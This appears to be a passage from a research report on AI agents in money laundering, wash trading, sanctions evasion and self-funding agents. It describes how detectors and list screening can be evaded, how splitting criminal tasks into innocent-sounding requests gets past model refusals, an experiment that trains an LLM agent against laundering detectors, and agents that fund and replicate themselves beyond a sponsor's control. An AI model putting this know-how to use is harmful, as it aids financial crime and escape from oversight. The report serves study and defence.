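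The closest match to the image-pack scheme involves a book. In 2018 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Patrick Reames, who had written books on commodities, had received a tax form showing almost $24,000 in earnings from Amazon's self-publishing service, far more than Reames had earned. Someone had used Reames's name to publish a book of computer-generated gibberish at $555 a copy. Reames suspected that the culprit was buying it with stolen cards and keeping the author's 60% share, in which case about 70 sales would account for the money. If so, the royalties were a way of laundering the proceeds of card fraud. Krebs reported no arrest, so this remains a suspicion. The case also suggests that the scheme didn't need good content, and so an agent's ability to write plausible listings matters a little less than it first appears.

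The best-documented case involves songs. On 6 October 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith had pleaded guilty in March to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The $10 million in that title is close to the figure in the original indictment.

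From 2017 to 2024, Smith uploaded AI-generated songs to streaming services and used up to 10,000 automated accounts at a time to play them (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). Prosecutors said he needed hundreds of thousands of tracks because the services would notice abnormally heavy streaming of one song (The Washington Times, 2026). At one point the accounts were playing more than 660,000 songs a day and earning over $1.2 million a year (WFAE, 2024, *NC musician charged with streaming fraud aided by AI*). That works out at about half a cent per play. A prosecutor told the court that the services did notice something, but Smith lied to them when they asked (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*).

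Smith was convicted of fraud, not laundering. The original charges included conspiracy to commit money laundering, Law360 reported, but his guilty plea did not cover that count. The economics also point to fraud. Streaming services share their revenue among rights holders, so each payment to Smith left less for everyone else, Cooke explains. The seller in the image-pack example pays in $90,000 and gets back $81,000, accepting the loss in return for an explanation of where the money came from. Smith's fake listeners brought in far more than they cost, and the extra money came at other musicians' expense. Smith's lawyers disputed that the scheme had really affected any artists and asked for no prison time, while prosecutors had wanted closer to four years.

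None of these cases involves an autonomous financial agent. Smith's scheme began in 2017, years before language models could plan purchases, and its bots played songs but didn't decide what to sell or how to spend the royalties. There appears to be no confirmed case of an agent laundering money through digital goods. Besides the Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt transfers, Marino and Juels list only one mishap, in which an agent tried to mine crypto without instructions, and that was not laundering either. Smith's case does show that a fraudster can use cheap AI content to spread a fraud across enough items to keep it going for years.

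### How well wash-trade detection works

Published estimates of wash trading vary widely because researchers look for different things. *NFT Wash Trading Detection* (Liu, Piccoli and colleagues, 2023) flagged any wallet that sold an NFT and bought the same one back within 30 days. Across seven popular collections, this rule caught an average of 0.14% of transactions. One flagged wallet sold a Bored Ape for about $8,500, bought it back four weeks later for about $17,000, and sold it the following month for about $75,000. The owner may have been manipulating the price, or may have regretted selling in a rising market. Across all the flagged cases, the later sales brought in about $1.6 million less than the buy-backs had cost, so if these were attempts to inflate prices, many failed.

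A trader with two wallets need not buy anything back with the first one. Tošić, Hrovatin and Vičič (2023), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore looked for connections between buyers and sellers:

1. They grouped wallets that had passed an NFT between them for free.
2. They merged groups whose wallets were connected by ordinary transfers of ether, following the money through up to four transfers.
3. They flagged any paid sale in which the buyer and seller belonged to the same group.

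This method flagged about 25% of the dollar volume in six collections. In a seventh, Meebits, it flagged about 94%, or $8.77 billion of $9.35 billion. A single Meebits token accounted for $179 million of suspected wash trades, in 273 of its 275 sales. The 0.14% and 25% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies had only three collections in common, and one counted transactions while the other measured value. A few very expensive fake sales can make up most of the value while adding little to the count.

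The more sensitive method also risks accusing more innocent people. Two strangers may appear linked because they both once paid the same third person. Tošić and colleagues removed more than 800 addresses belonging to exchanges and mining pools, which would otherwise have connected almost everybody. They had no set of confirmed wash trades to test against, so they decided how far to trace transfers from the shape of the results, choosing a cut-off where 15% of accounts in their trial appeared linked. The 25% figure therefore depends partly on a judgement that nobody has been able to check.

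*Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (2026) tested Conan, a method that searches for groups of accounts with unusually concentrated flows of money between them, against wash traders whom NFT communities had already identified. Of the accounts that an earlier method flagged, 55.61% were wash traders. Conan raised this to 98.98% and found 15 wash traders that the earlier method had missed. These percentages measure how many flagged accounts were wash traders, not how many wash traders went undetected. Conan reached 98.98% with a setting that narrows the search to a core group.

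Initial suspicions often remain unconfirmed after closer checks. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) used price and volume data to find 3,264 possible instances of wash trading in memecoins, then examined the underlying transactions. It found strong evidence for only 1,014 of them, or 31%. Most of these came from one test for traders who bought and sold without taking real market risk.

Estimates of wash trading in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, also depend on the method used. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) looked for accounts that traded directly with themselves or immediately reversed a trade on Polymarket. It found a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 markets, which it treats as a lower bound. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) analysed the wider network of counterparties in a different set of Polymarket markets and flagged 13.8% of traded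 shares.

Much of this would not carry over to the image-pack scheme. A buy-back rule would find nothing, because each sale delivers a new copy and no copy returns to the seller. The test for riskless trading would work poorly for the same reason. The buyers' money would still be linked to the seller's, and on a public blockchain an outsider could look for those links much as Tošić and colleagues did. An ordinary marketplace, however, keeps its sales records private. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) describes a similar obstacle at centralised crypto exchanges, where public data do not show who traded with whom, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs such as unusual trade sizes and rounding.

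The marketplace is much better placed because it can see logins, devices, downloads and payouts. It may have no anti-money-laundering duty to look, though the bank that receives the payout does. Even complete records would show only that the seller and the buyers were the same person. A laundering case would still need evidence of the crime that produced the $90,000, because someone who buys their own image packs with legally earned wages has faked sales without laundering money.

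## Automated movement of criminal funds through many accounts

The fake customers in the image-pack example needed $90,000 of criminal money in their accounts before they could spend it. Moving money there without leaving an obvious trail is called layering, and it consists mostly of small, routine transfers that are easy to automate.

Launderers moved money in bulk long before language models could plan. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, traced 2,364 transfers that carried money stolen from the exchange KuCoin in 2020 towards a mixer, and another 1,131 after the money left it. The launderers are unlikely to have made so many transfers by hand. An agent would therefore replace scripts as much as people, and its advantage over a script varies by task.

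| Part of the job | What scripts already do | What a planning agent might add | What investigators can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining accounts | Create crypto wallets in bulk, send mass recruitment messages | Hold conversations with possible mules | Shared devices, similar documents, close opening dates |
| Splitting | Divide a sum by a set rule | Make amounts look more like ordinary spending | Small payments that add up to a known sum |
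| Routing | Follow a fixed list of accounts | Change the plan after a freeze | A common source of funds |
| Timing | Pay on a schedule | React to events | Bursts of activity across supposedly unrelated accounts |
| Recombining | Sweep balances into one place | Write an explanation for each payment | A common destination |

The third column is mostly inference. FATF's 2025 horizon scan warns of a potential risk that agents will reroute payments in real time and adapt to a bank's controls. If the warning is right, an agent's advantage over a script is that it can handle exceptions. When a bank freezes an account or asks a mule what a payment was for, a script stops and a person has to step in, whereas an agent could draft a reply or pick another account.

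### FATF's two scenarios

One example is the professional launderer's set of agents described earlier. Besides shopping and making deposits, the agents gamble and play games, and bots time the small transfers for moments "when risk is lowest". FATF describes this as layering combined with smurfing (splitting a large sum into payments small enough to escape attention).

In the other scenario, the agents also recruit and manage the mules. They make large numbers of tiny payments into hundreds of mule bank accounts, use deepfakes to pass identity checks, and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling and gaming sites.

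FATF does not say whether it drew either scenario from a real case. The mule scenario reads more like a real case because it specifies an industry, a number of accounts and a rough monthly total, but any case behind it could have involved mules and ordinary scripts. Only the false identities and deepfakes have clear support elsewhere in the scan.

Launderers already work on a larger scale than this without agents. FATF's July 2026 update describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, or roughly $95 million a month. It also describes a fraud network that allegedly laundered about €460 million, partly through exchange accounts in different names, before Spanish police broke it up in June 2025. FATF mentions no AI agents in either case.

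FATF's update is more tentative about AI. It says coding assistants and agents "may" help hackers find flaws in smart contracts and write code to exploit them, which would make attacks faster and more precise. Thieves can then split up the stolen assets and move them quickly through stablecoins, bridges and several exchanges, though they don't need AI to do this. FATF adds that criminals may run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are publicly available, on their own hardware. This would let them avoid the safeguards of commercial services and automate "fund-flow design", which means deciding where the money goes. That phrase is the closest the update comes to describing an agent that launders money, and FATF gives no example of a case.

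### What a million dollars costs to move

A launderer who wants to move $1 million in payments of no more than $900 needs at least 1,112 payments.

At a network fee of one cent each, the 1,112 payments cost $11.12. A person who took five minutes over each one would need almost 93 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. If the money has to pass through five accounts in a row, there are 5,560 transfers, which would cost $55.60 in fees and take a person 463 hours.

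A script cuts those hours to almost nothing, so using an agent saves little more time. But if banks query one payment in fifty, the launderer has to answer about 22 queries about the first 1,112 payments, each in the name of a different account holder and with a different story. This is skilled work that a script cannot do but an agent perhaps could.

Accounts are a much larger expense. If the mules keep 5% of what they handle (another invented figure), they cost $50,000, which makes the fees negligible and the labour a minor expense. An agent cannot reduce that cost much unless it finds cheaper mules or does without them.

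### Why small payments offer limited cover

A $900 payment is just below the $1,000 threshold above which FATF's standards require a crypto company to identify even an occasional customer. But the standards count payments that appear to be linked as one, so a company that recognises the link has to treat the 1,112 payments as a single payment of about $1 million. Thresholds matter even less for regular customers, because banks monitor their accounts whatever the size of the payments, and FATF's standards call for reports of suspicious transactions of any size.

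Splitting payments can also be a crime in itself. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add up the cash they know one person has deposited or withdrawn in a day. Breaking up a sum to avoid the report is an offence called structuring, even if the money comes from a legal source. The offence mainly concerns cash reports and certain record-keeping rules, so it would not cover every chain of small stablecoin transfers. Where it does not apply, prosecutors would need to prove laundering.

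Accounts are also scarce. An agent can create a million self-hosted wallets for almost nothing, but getting ordinary money out still requires accounts at businesses that check their customers. In the example above, the launderer needs 112 accounts if each takes ten payments. An agent may be able to persuade 112 people to lend their accounts, but any of them can back out, keep the money or talk to the police. Accounts opened with false identities avoid that problem if the identities pass the checks.

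The accounts also have to be coordinated, which leaves evidence. Fu and colleagues examined 27 thefts on Ethereum from 2020 to 2025, in which attackers put about $1.1 billion through mixers. On average, 90.1% of the addresses that paid into a mixer in a given case shared a funder with another such address, and a third of the case's deposits came in its busiest hour. The researchers used patterns like these to build a detector. In cases not used to build it, 95.76% of the transactions it flagged were laundering.

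These links are more reliable over an hour than over a year. Launderers often switched to new addresses between bursts of activity, and in the median case about two-thirds of pairs of active hours shared no addresses. An agent that planned each burst separately could weaken the links further, though it would still need to draw on the same stolen money.

A bank would have a harder time finding FATF's mule network, because it sees only its own customers. *AMLgentex* (2025) lists the obstacles, including networks that span several banks, privacy rules that limit what banks can share, and criminals who change their methods. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a monitoring system tested on simulated German payments, reproduces another problem. Banks know a payment was criminal only if their old system flagged it and an investigator agreed, so laundering that the old system missed is recorded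 as legitimate. A new detector trained on those records learns to miss the same kinds of laundering.

### Simulated launderers against detectors

Banks rarely share customer data, so researchers test automated laundering on simulated payments. The most direct experiment is *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a language-model agent edited laundering networks from an existing set of simulated bank transactions to make them harder to detect. The agent worked without feedback in one version. In another, the researchers first trained it against a detector, rewarding edits that made the detector less accurate.

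They then measured how well two kinds of detector found the laundering. One examined the network of payments between accounts, while the other examined each transaction separately. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector ranks real laundering near the top of its list of suspected cases.

| Laundering networks | Network detector | Transaction detector |
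|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| Edited by the agent without feedback | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Edited by the agent after training | 0.512 | 0.328 |

Without feedback, the agent made the laundering harder for one detector to find but slightly easier for the other. Training made it harder for both to find. When the researchers trained the agent against a transaction detector and then tested it on the network detector, the network detector's score fell to 0.430. This is the most worrying result because it means a launderer may not need a copy of a particular bank's system to practise against.

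The detectors got worse but still worked. Even in that last test, the network detector ranked a randomly chosen laundering payment above a randomly chosen honest one about 97 times in 100, compared with 99 times for the original networks. But laundering is so rare that a small loss of accuracy can fill the top of the detector's ranking with innocent customers' payments. In the larger dataset that Chen and colleagues built themselves, only one payment in 653 was laundering.

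The experiment also favoured the launderer in important ways. The agent could add accounts for free, although accounts are the scarce resource for real launderers. Its training reward came from the detector's accuracy figures, whereas a real launderer learns only whether a payment went through or an account was frozen, and can lose money and an account with each failed attempt. The experiment did not include phone calls from bank employees to customers. The detectors also lacked the customer profiles that banks have. Chen and colleagues found that, in their own dataset, adding profile information such as a customer's social and economic background improved average precision for every detector they tried it on, though sometimes only slightly.

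Such simulations can give misleading results. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) trained eight types of simulated adversary, including one that laundered through mixers, against a blockchain detector. In one evaluation, the adversaries started from the 100 addresses that the detector already rated most suspicious. The addresses they touched got high scores, but a second run from 2,000 random addresses showed that this was due to the choice of starting addresses. The paper does not claim that its simulated economy resembles a real market.

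Detectors can train against simulated launderers too. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) describes a method that alters the payment network at every training step, within a fixed limit, so that the detector trains on new ways of hiding laundering. Whichever side has better data will probably gain more from this kind of training, and banks have data on real customers.

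### Do language models refuse to help?

Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about how often AI models help with financial misconduct. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 20,088 evaluations of 14 models at the UK's AI Security Institute, covering romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of responses. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found that nine open-weight models gave harmful answers to between 53% and 92% of 989 prompts about financial misconduct.

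The studies have little in common beyond their general subject. Dimino and colleagues used models of at most 72 billion parameters, well below the frontier, and gave them background instructions that encouraged them to answer. Mai and colleagues included leading commercial models from 2025, which have since been superseded, and required more of an answer before counting it as useful to a criminal. Two open-weight models in their study with safety training removed produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across all the models they tested. This is broadly consistent with Dimino and colleagues' results.

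Neither study provides much evidence about laundering. Mai and colleagues did not test it, and only 29 of the 989 prompts in the other study concerned it, with no results reported separately for them. Neither study gave a model an account and asked it to move money. Such a task could be a harder test for the safeguards, because a single step in a laundering chain is usually just a payment. Mai and colleagues found that models helped more when the researchers split a criminal task into innocent-sounding requests. An agent told to pay 1,112 invoices may find no reason to refuse, particularly if another agent wrote the invoices.

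### How fast stolen money moves

FATF's 2025 scan warns that AI tools can split assets and move them between countries "in near real time". The figures people cite for laundering in seconds come from Global Ledger, which sells tracing software. They describe hackers generally, with no evidence that AI agents were involved. GCFFC's *Global Ledger Publishes First-Ever Industry Report on Money Laundering Timing* (2025), an announcement from an anti-crime coalition, cites a theft in which the first funds moved after four seconds, more than 75 times faster than the alerting system. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026), which covers the full year, reports a fastest time of two seconds.

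Global Ledger's average times for the same 255 hacks are much longer. The first movement came about 17 hours after the theft, the first deposit at a mixer or an exchange after about 5.2 days, and the last deposit after 9.3 days. The report's headline that first movements became twice as fast in the second half of 2025 refers only to the fastest case. The average time to the first movement rose from 15 hours to nearly 19, and the average time to the last deposit rose from about 8 days to 10.6.

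Even the 9.3-day average is probably too low. About half of the stolen money had not been spent, and a hack whose proceeds are still in a wallet has no last deposit to include. Money that has reached a mixer or an exchange also may not be spendable yet.

Fu and colleagues independently found even longer laundering times. In their 27 cases, stolen funds took a median of 10.5 days to reach a mixer, compared with 2.8 hours for the mixer's other users. After leaving the mixer, the stolen funds took another 6.7 days to reach an identifiable service such as an exchange, compared with two hours for other users' funds. The median case lasted about 290 days, and the longest almost three years. These were publicly documented thefts that involved mixers, so they may overrepresent patient thieves with a lot to hide.

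The North Korean theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, mentioned earlier, is an example of slower laundering. *RiskTagger* (2025) dates the theft to 21 February. *LOCARD* (2026) found a surge in swaps from ether to bitcoin between 1 and 3 March, more than a week later, that coincided with reports of the laundering. *FlowShield* (2026) found that the mix of transaction types changed from day to day during the laundering. By contrast, Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) describes the hackers of Kelp DAO, a decentralised-finance service, racing to move their money while parts of the industry tried to block them. They moved about $175 million into two new wallets.

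Transfers already take seconds, so faster software would not shorten most of these delays. Global Ledger thinks thieves often wait deliberately until investigators are paying less attention. An agent might help more with this waiting than with speed, because it can check a few hundred wallets every day for a year, while a human accomplice might lose interest or ask for a larger share.

The claim about seconds is partly right, because victims are often slow to notice or announce a theft. In about 76% of the 2025 hacks, the money moved before any public report, and in nearly 20% all of it had reached a mixer or an exchange by then. Software can score payments quickly enough to help. *KONTOGRAPH* aims for a decision within 200 milliseconds, and *FlowShield* takes about 0.02 milliseconds per transaction, although it is meant for investigations after a theft. But a quick score does little good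 if nobody reads it until the next working day.

Agents might also speed up investigations. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 24 real cases and 5.05 million Ethereum transfers, in which an agent starts with a few clues and decides which accounts to follow. They describe such tracing as still largely manual. Investigators may therefore have more manual work left to automate than launderers, who have used scripts for years.

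## Sanctions evasion with agents

Money laundering hides the criminal origin of money, while sanctions evasion hides who is paying, who is being paid or what is being bought, and the money may have been earned legally. A blocked manufacturer might pay through an obscure trading firm, a remote worker might collect wages for a sanctioned government, or an order for drone components might describe them as spare parts for tractors.

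Sanctions evasion may lack much of the evidence that exposes money launderers, because an evader need not split up a sum and put it back together. A single payment of ordinary size, at a fair price, for goods that are actually delivered can be a serious breach. Asking customers where their money came from may not help, since the source may be legitimate. The two crimes do overlap, however. North Korea steals cryptocurrency, so it has to hide both where the funds came from and who receives them.

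### FATF's sanctions adviser

One scenario in FATF's 2025 scan involves a sanctions-evasion specialist at a small trust and company service provider, a firm that sets up and administers companies for clients. The specialist uses an agentic system that combines planning agents, a structured database of jurisdictions and company types, and language models that search legal texts. The system compares the options and ranks routes for moving funds and goods with the least scrutiny. FATF calls it "conceivable" that evaders would go further and use a similar agent to set up shell import-export firms in places with few customer checks, backed by the invented suppliers, websites and shipping papers described earlier.

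The adviser holds no money, so it falls outside Mao and colleagues' definition of an agent. It does the work of a crooked consultant, much of which is reading largely public material. FATF warns that criminals could use bots to search regulators' publications, including country evaluations, for weak jurisdictions. Language models are good at comparing long documents and at writing a catalogue or a year of business emails. They are less reliable on obscure or recent rules, and an evader who relies on an exemption the model made up could lose the whole shipment.

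Other steps depend on people outside the scheme. A model can draft every form, but it cannot make these people accept them. A registrar has to register the new company, which creates a record of when it was formed and usually of who directs it. A bank has to open an account and should ask who owns the company. A carrier has to load any physical goods, and customs officers can inspect them.

The adviser might be most useful for finding the company registrar and the bank that do the fewest checks. The resulting company could still look strange to a careful supplier, for example if it is two months old, has no staff and orders $1 million of microelectronics. Data and computing power are easier to buy through such a company because they don't have to be shipped and, if the seller accepts stablecoins, the buyer doesn't need a bank.

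### North Korean thefts, wages and arms deals

North Korea has the best-documented evasion network. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report from a sanctions monitoring team of 11 governments, attributes to it at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later put the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

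A single theft of $6.3 billion in 2026 was about three times as large as that. North Korean hackers robbed Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, on or about 29 October, according to the FBI statement in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Crypto platforms froze $2.7 billion of the stolen funds, according to Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). On 23 November, the US Department of Justice moved to forfeit over $1.1 billion, according to its *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* estimates that $7.4 billion of what the country has stolen since 2017 was taken in 2026.

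Stolen crypto usually has to be converted into ordinary money before it can pay for a weapons programme, and the network depends heavily on people for this step. MSMT describes private brokers, mostly in China, who take the crypto and pay out its value in ordinary money, minus a cut. They often pay into accounts held in Chinese citizens' names but controlled by North Koreans. At least 15 Chinese banks have handled such money. One broker in Hong Kong helped cash out more than $100 million from the Bybit theft of February 2025, and the thieves had probably cashed out all of the stolen money by that September.

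Thieves without such help can struggle to launder what they steal. In March 2024, probable North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million from the blockchain game Munchables, where one of them worked as a developer. They cashed out only $6,220. The bridges they tried either capped each transfer at about 3 ether or made them wait 14 days. They returned the money the next day. MSMT's account suggests they knew how to write smart contracts but had not planned the laundering. An AI adviser might have warned them about these limits but could not have removed them.

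The IT workers' usual business is closer to pure sanctions evasion. They take remote jobs under false identities, and the employer may get the software it paid for without knowing who receives the wages. MSMT estimates that they earned North Korea $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Each worker has a quota of at least $10,000 a month and may keep as little as 5 to 10% of the income. On 28 October 2026, OFAC sanctioned ten people and one entity over these schemes. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026) reports that one of those sanctioned, a Russian intermediary, had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials since January 2025.

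North Korea also trades in USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether. In late 2024, according to MSMT, North Korea's main arms dealer had a contract to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT. Another official sold military communications equipment to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in USDT. Some of the larger deals were only attempted, including a sale of several tons of gold for about $300 million. Using USDT means the parties don't have to carry cash across borders, but Tether can freeze the tokens.

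### Russia's rouble stablecoin

The Russian company A7 launched a rouble stablecoin, A7A5, in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025. More than $100 billion passed through it in its first year, according to *Санкційна петля затягнулася* from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. Few suppliers outside Russia want roubles, but *A7A5*, a podcast from the London defence institute RUSI, explains that the coin can be exchanged for USDT, a dollar stablecoin. A Russian importer could in principle pay a foreign supplier in USDT without the supplier's records showing a payment from a Russian bank.

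The token is part of a wider shift. Companies in the industry have told FATF that evasion networks are moving from domestic exchanges to offshore intermediaries, global exchanges, private brokers and stablecoins. The same channels can be used to pay for weapons and drone components, and they serve more than one country. When OFAC designated A7 as a significant transnational criminal organisation, the US government described it as a shadow banking network with Russian ties that Iran used to evade sanctions. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reported the decision on 2 October 2026.

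Sanctions seem to have hurt A7A5. In August 2026 the head of PSB, a Russian state bank linked to the token, said that A7A5 had turned over nearly $140 billion since its launch. Two weeks earlier, the blockchain analysis company Elliptic had said that sanctions had almost choked it, and 24 Канал reported a 96% fall in trading. These claims are compatible because the $140 billion is a running total, which doesn't fall when trading does, although *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* (Staunstrup, 2026) concludes that they cannot both be right. If more than $100 billion of the turnover came in the first year, less than $40 billion came in the months that followed. Turnover also counts the same money each time it moves, so neither figure shows how many goods Russia bought.

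### Where AI has turned up

Investigators have found North Koreans using AI mainly to get hired and to break into computers. In one campaign, they used tools such as ChatGPT to create false identities for remote job applications. Files they accidentally exposed included CVs, self-introduction scripts and model interview answers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reports that hackers also use chatbots to write more convincing phishing messages and to develop malware. OpenAI said in February 2025 that North Korean users had used its tools to debug code and research cryptocurrency. TraderTraitor, the group the FBI blames for the Binance theft, obtained accounts with ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek.

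The evidence that AI moves the money is much weaker. In its October 2026 announcement, OFAC said the IT-worker networks had used cryptocurrency transactions, laundering techniques and emerging technologies, including AI tools, "to generate and transfer millions of dollars". That wording would fit a network that used AI to win jobs but relied on people to move the wages.

The Binance theft is a better test because so many people watched the money move. Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets, 11 blockchains and 40,000 transactions, with funds reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). At that rate, reaching 12,000 wallets would take about three and a half days without a break. But Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought the laundering was probably automated with human oversight, not carried out by an AI agent. An investigator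 at Chainalysis similarly said the procedures were prepared in advance, so each stage began once a wallet had funds.

Robinson was judging from the outside, and it is unclear whose software it was. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, observers were mostly watching the launderers. There appears to be no public evidence that the Russian networks, which already have a state bank and cooperative exchanges, use AI agents.

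### How list screening works

Banks and exchanges look for sanctioned parties by checking names against the sanctions lists, looking up who owns a company, and checking wallet addresses against those that governments have published.

Name checks have to allow for aliases and different spellings of, say, a Russian or Korean name. Loose matching stops more innocent people with similar names, while strict matching misses more of the people on the list. Neither helps if the account is in someone else's name, like the Chinese accounts that North Korea uses. FATF also describes offshore exchanges that pose as retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges. The licensed exchange can screen the account holder correctly and still know nothing about the people whose money passes through the account.

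Ownership checks require more work. Suppose a blocked person owns half of company A, and company A owns half of company B. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, A counts as blocked, and therefore so does B, even though the person's indirect share of B is only a quarter. If B was founded yesterday, it is already blocked, but its name is on no list. A company register may show that B is new, but many registers don't reveal the ultimate owner, and some that do only record what the company reported.

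Address checks give a definite match or no match, but the lists they use go out of date quickly. After the Binance theft, the FBI published addresses that held the stolen money and asked the industry to block transactions with or derived from those addresses. If the launderers kept adding a wallet every 25 seconds, a complete list would be missing 3,456 wallets a day later. Screening companies therefore also trace money sent on from the known addresses. Elliptic warned that a wallet could pass a check and receive stolen funds a few hours later, so "one-off checks and static lists won't catch it".

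### When an honest agent buys from a sanctioned seller

These gaps can lead an agent to pay a sanctioned party even when its principal has no criminal intent. Suppose a research firm's agent buys satellite images for $40 from a seller that has a website and a wallet address but gives no company name. The agent pays in stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet, so no bank or exchange screens the payment. Three months later, investigators link the seller's wallet to a North Korean front company that was already on OFAC's list. The firm has dealt with a blocked party and can face a civil penalty under US law, even if it didn't know who the seller was.

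The agent could have made several checks before paying, each with a blind spot.

| Check before paying | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the address with published lists | A wallet that a government has already named | A wallet created that morning |
| Look at where the wallet's money came from | Past payments from a listed address | Links that appear later or that analysts haven't found |
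| Ask for a legal name and country | A listed person, or a refusal to answer | A stolen or invented identity |
| Search the company register | A very new company, or a listed director | An owner whom the register doesn't show |
| Read the website and documents | Copied text, inconsistent addresses | Well-made fabrications |

The last check is the easiest for a language model, but FATF's scenario gives a reason to trust it least, because a similar model could have written the website. Records that the seller didn't write, such as the wallet's history or the company's registration date, are harder to fake. A server's location is also poor evidence. MSMT found that North Koreans had used servers in the Netherlands for hacking and laundering, so an agent renting computing power in Amsterdam cannot assume that the seller is Dutch.

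An agent buying from a wallet with no known history cannot find out who holds its private key, however much it checks. The agent's safest choice would be to refuse sellers who won't identify themselves, but that would exclude some honest ones, including hobbyists who sell data for a few cents.

The cost of checking a wallet matters more for small purchases. Suppose a check costs two cents. Checking the seller before every one-cent weather forecast would triple the price of the forecast. An agent that buys 1,000 forecasts a day from one seller could check once a day and add only 0.2% to its bill, but it would then rely on an answer up to 24 hours old, which is the weakness Elliptic warned about. A principal could reasonably accept that for an established weather service and insist on a fresh check for a wallet that first appeared last week.

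There appears to be no public case of an agent making such a purchase, but human employers make a similar mistake when they hire a North Korean IT worker. Employers can read a CV and hold a video interview without learning who gets the wages. MSMT advises them to verify identity documents, question requests to pay an account in a different name, and avoid paying in cryptocurrency. An agent that hires freelancers could follow the same advice if it paid by bank transfer, but if it had only a wallet address, it would have no account name to compare with the documents.

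## Agents that pay for themselves

The research firm's agent in the last example stops buying when the firm stops topping up its wallet. A self-funding agent would keep operating because its income covers its running costs. It might still work for its principal, but it would no longer need the principal's money, which is what banks, courts and sanctions offices are best at cutting off.

### The break-even condition

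Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out when an agent counts as self-funding. Over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference costs are what the agent pays to run the language model. Tool costs cover outside services it buys, such as data, and cloud costs cover renting its server and storage. Transaction costs are payment fees, and retry costs are the money it wastes on failed attempts.

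Suppose an agent spends $12 a day on inference, $3 on tools, $4 on cloud, $0.50 on transactions and $2.50 on retries, for a total of $22. It attempts 30 small tasks a day, completes 70% of them and earns $1 for each success. Its income is $21, so it loses $1 a day and stops when its savings run out. These figures are invented, but they show that a small change in costs or income can determine whether an agent pays for itself.

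| Situation | Daily cost | Daily income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $22.00 | $21.00 | −$1.00 |
| Inference falls by half | $16.00 | $21.00 | +$5.00 |
| Inference falls by half and customers now pay 75 cents | $16.00 | $15.75 | −$0.25 |

The last row matters because cheaper inference also helps the agent's competitors, who can then cut their prices. If inference costs fell only to $10.50, the agent would make an average of 50 cents a day but still lose money on about four days in ten, because its number of successes varies. It would need savings to get through a run of losing days.

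Poor purchases can also use up a surplus. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well 12 models spent a client's money, with real USDC payments. The models faced 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions that required live data. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually a repeat charge or a quote above the list price. The estimated waste ranged from $21 in every $100 for Claude Fable 5.2 to almost $71 for GPT-6 Luna. Some simulated sellers tried to cheat, so an agent that bought from honest sellers would probably waste less.

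### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues treat self-funding as the second of four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn, hold and spend enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its server |
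| 3. Replicating | Rent new servers and start copies of itself | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones start |
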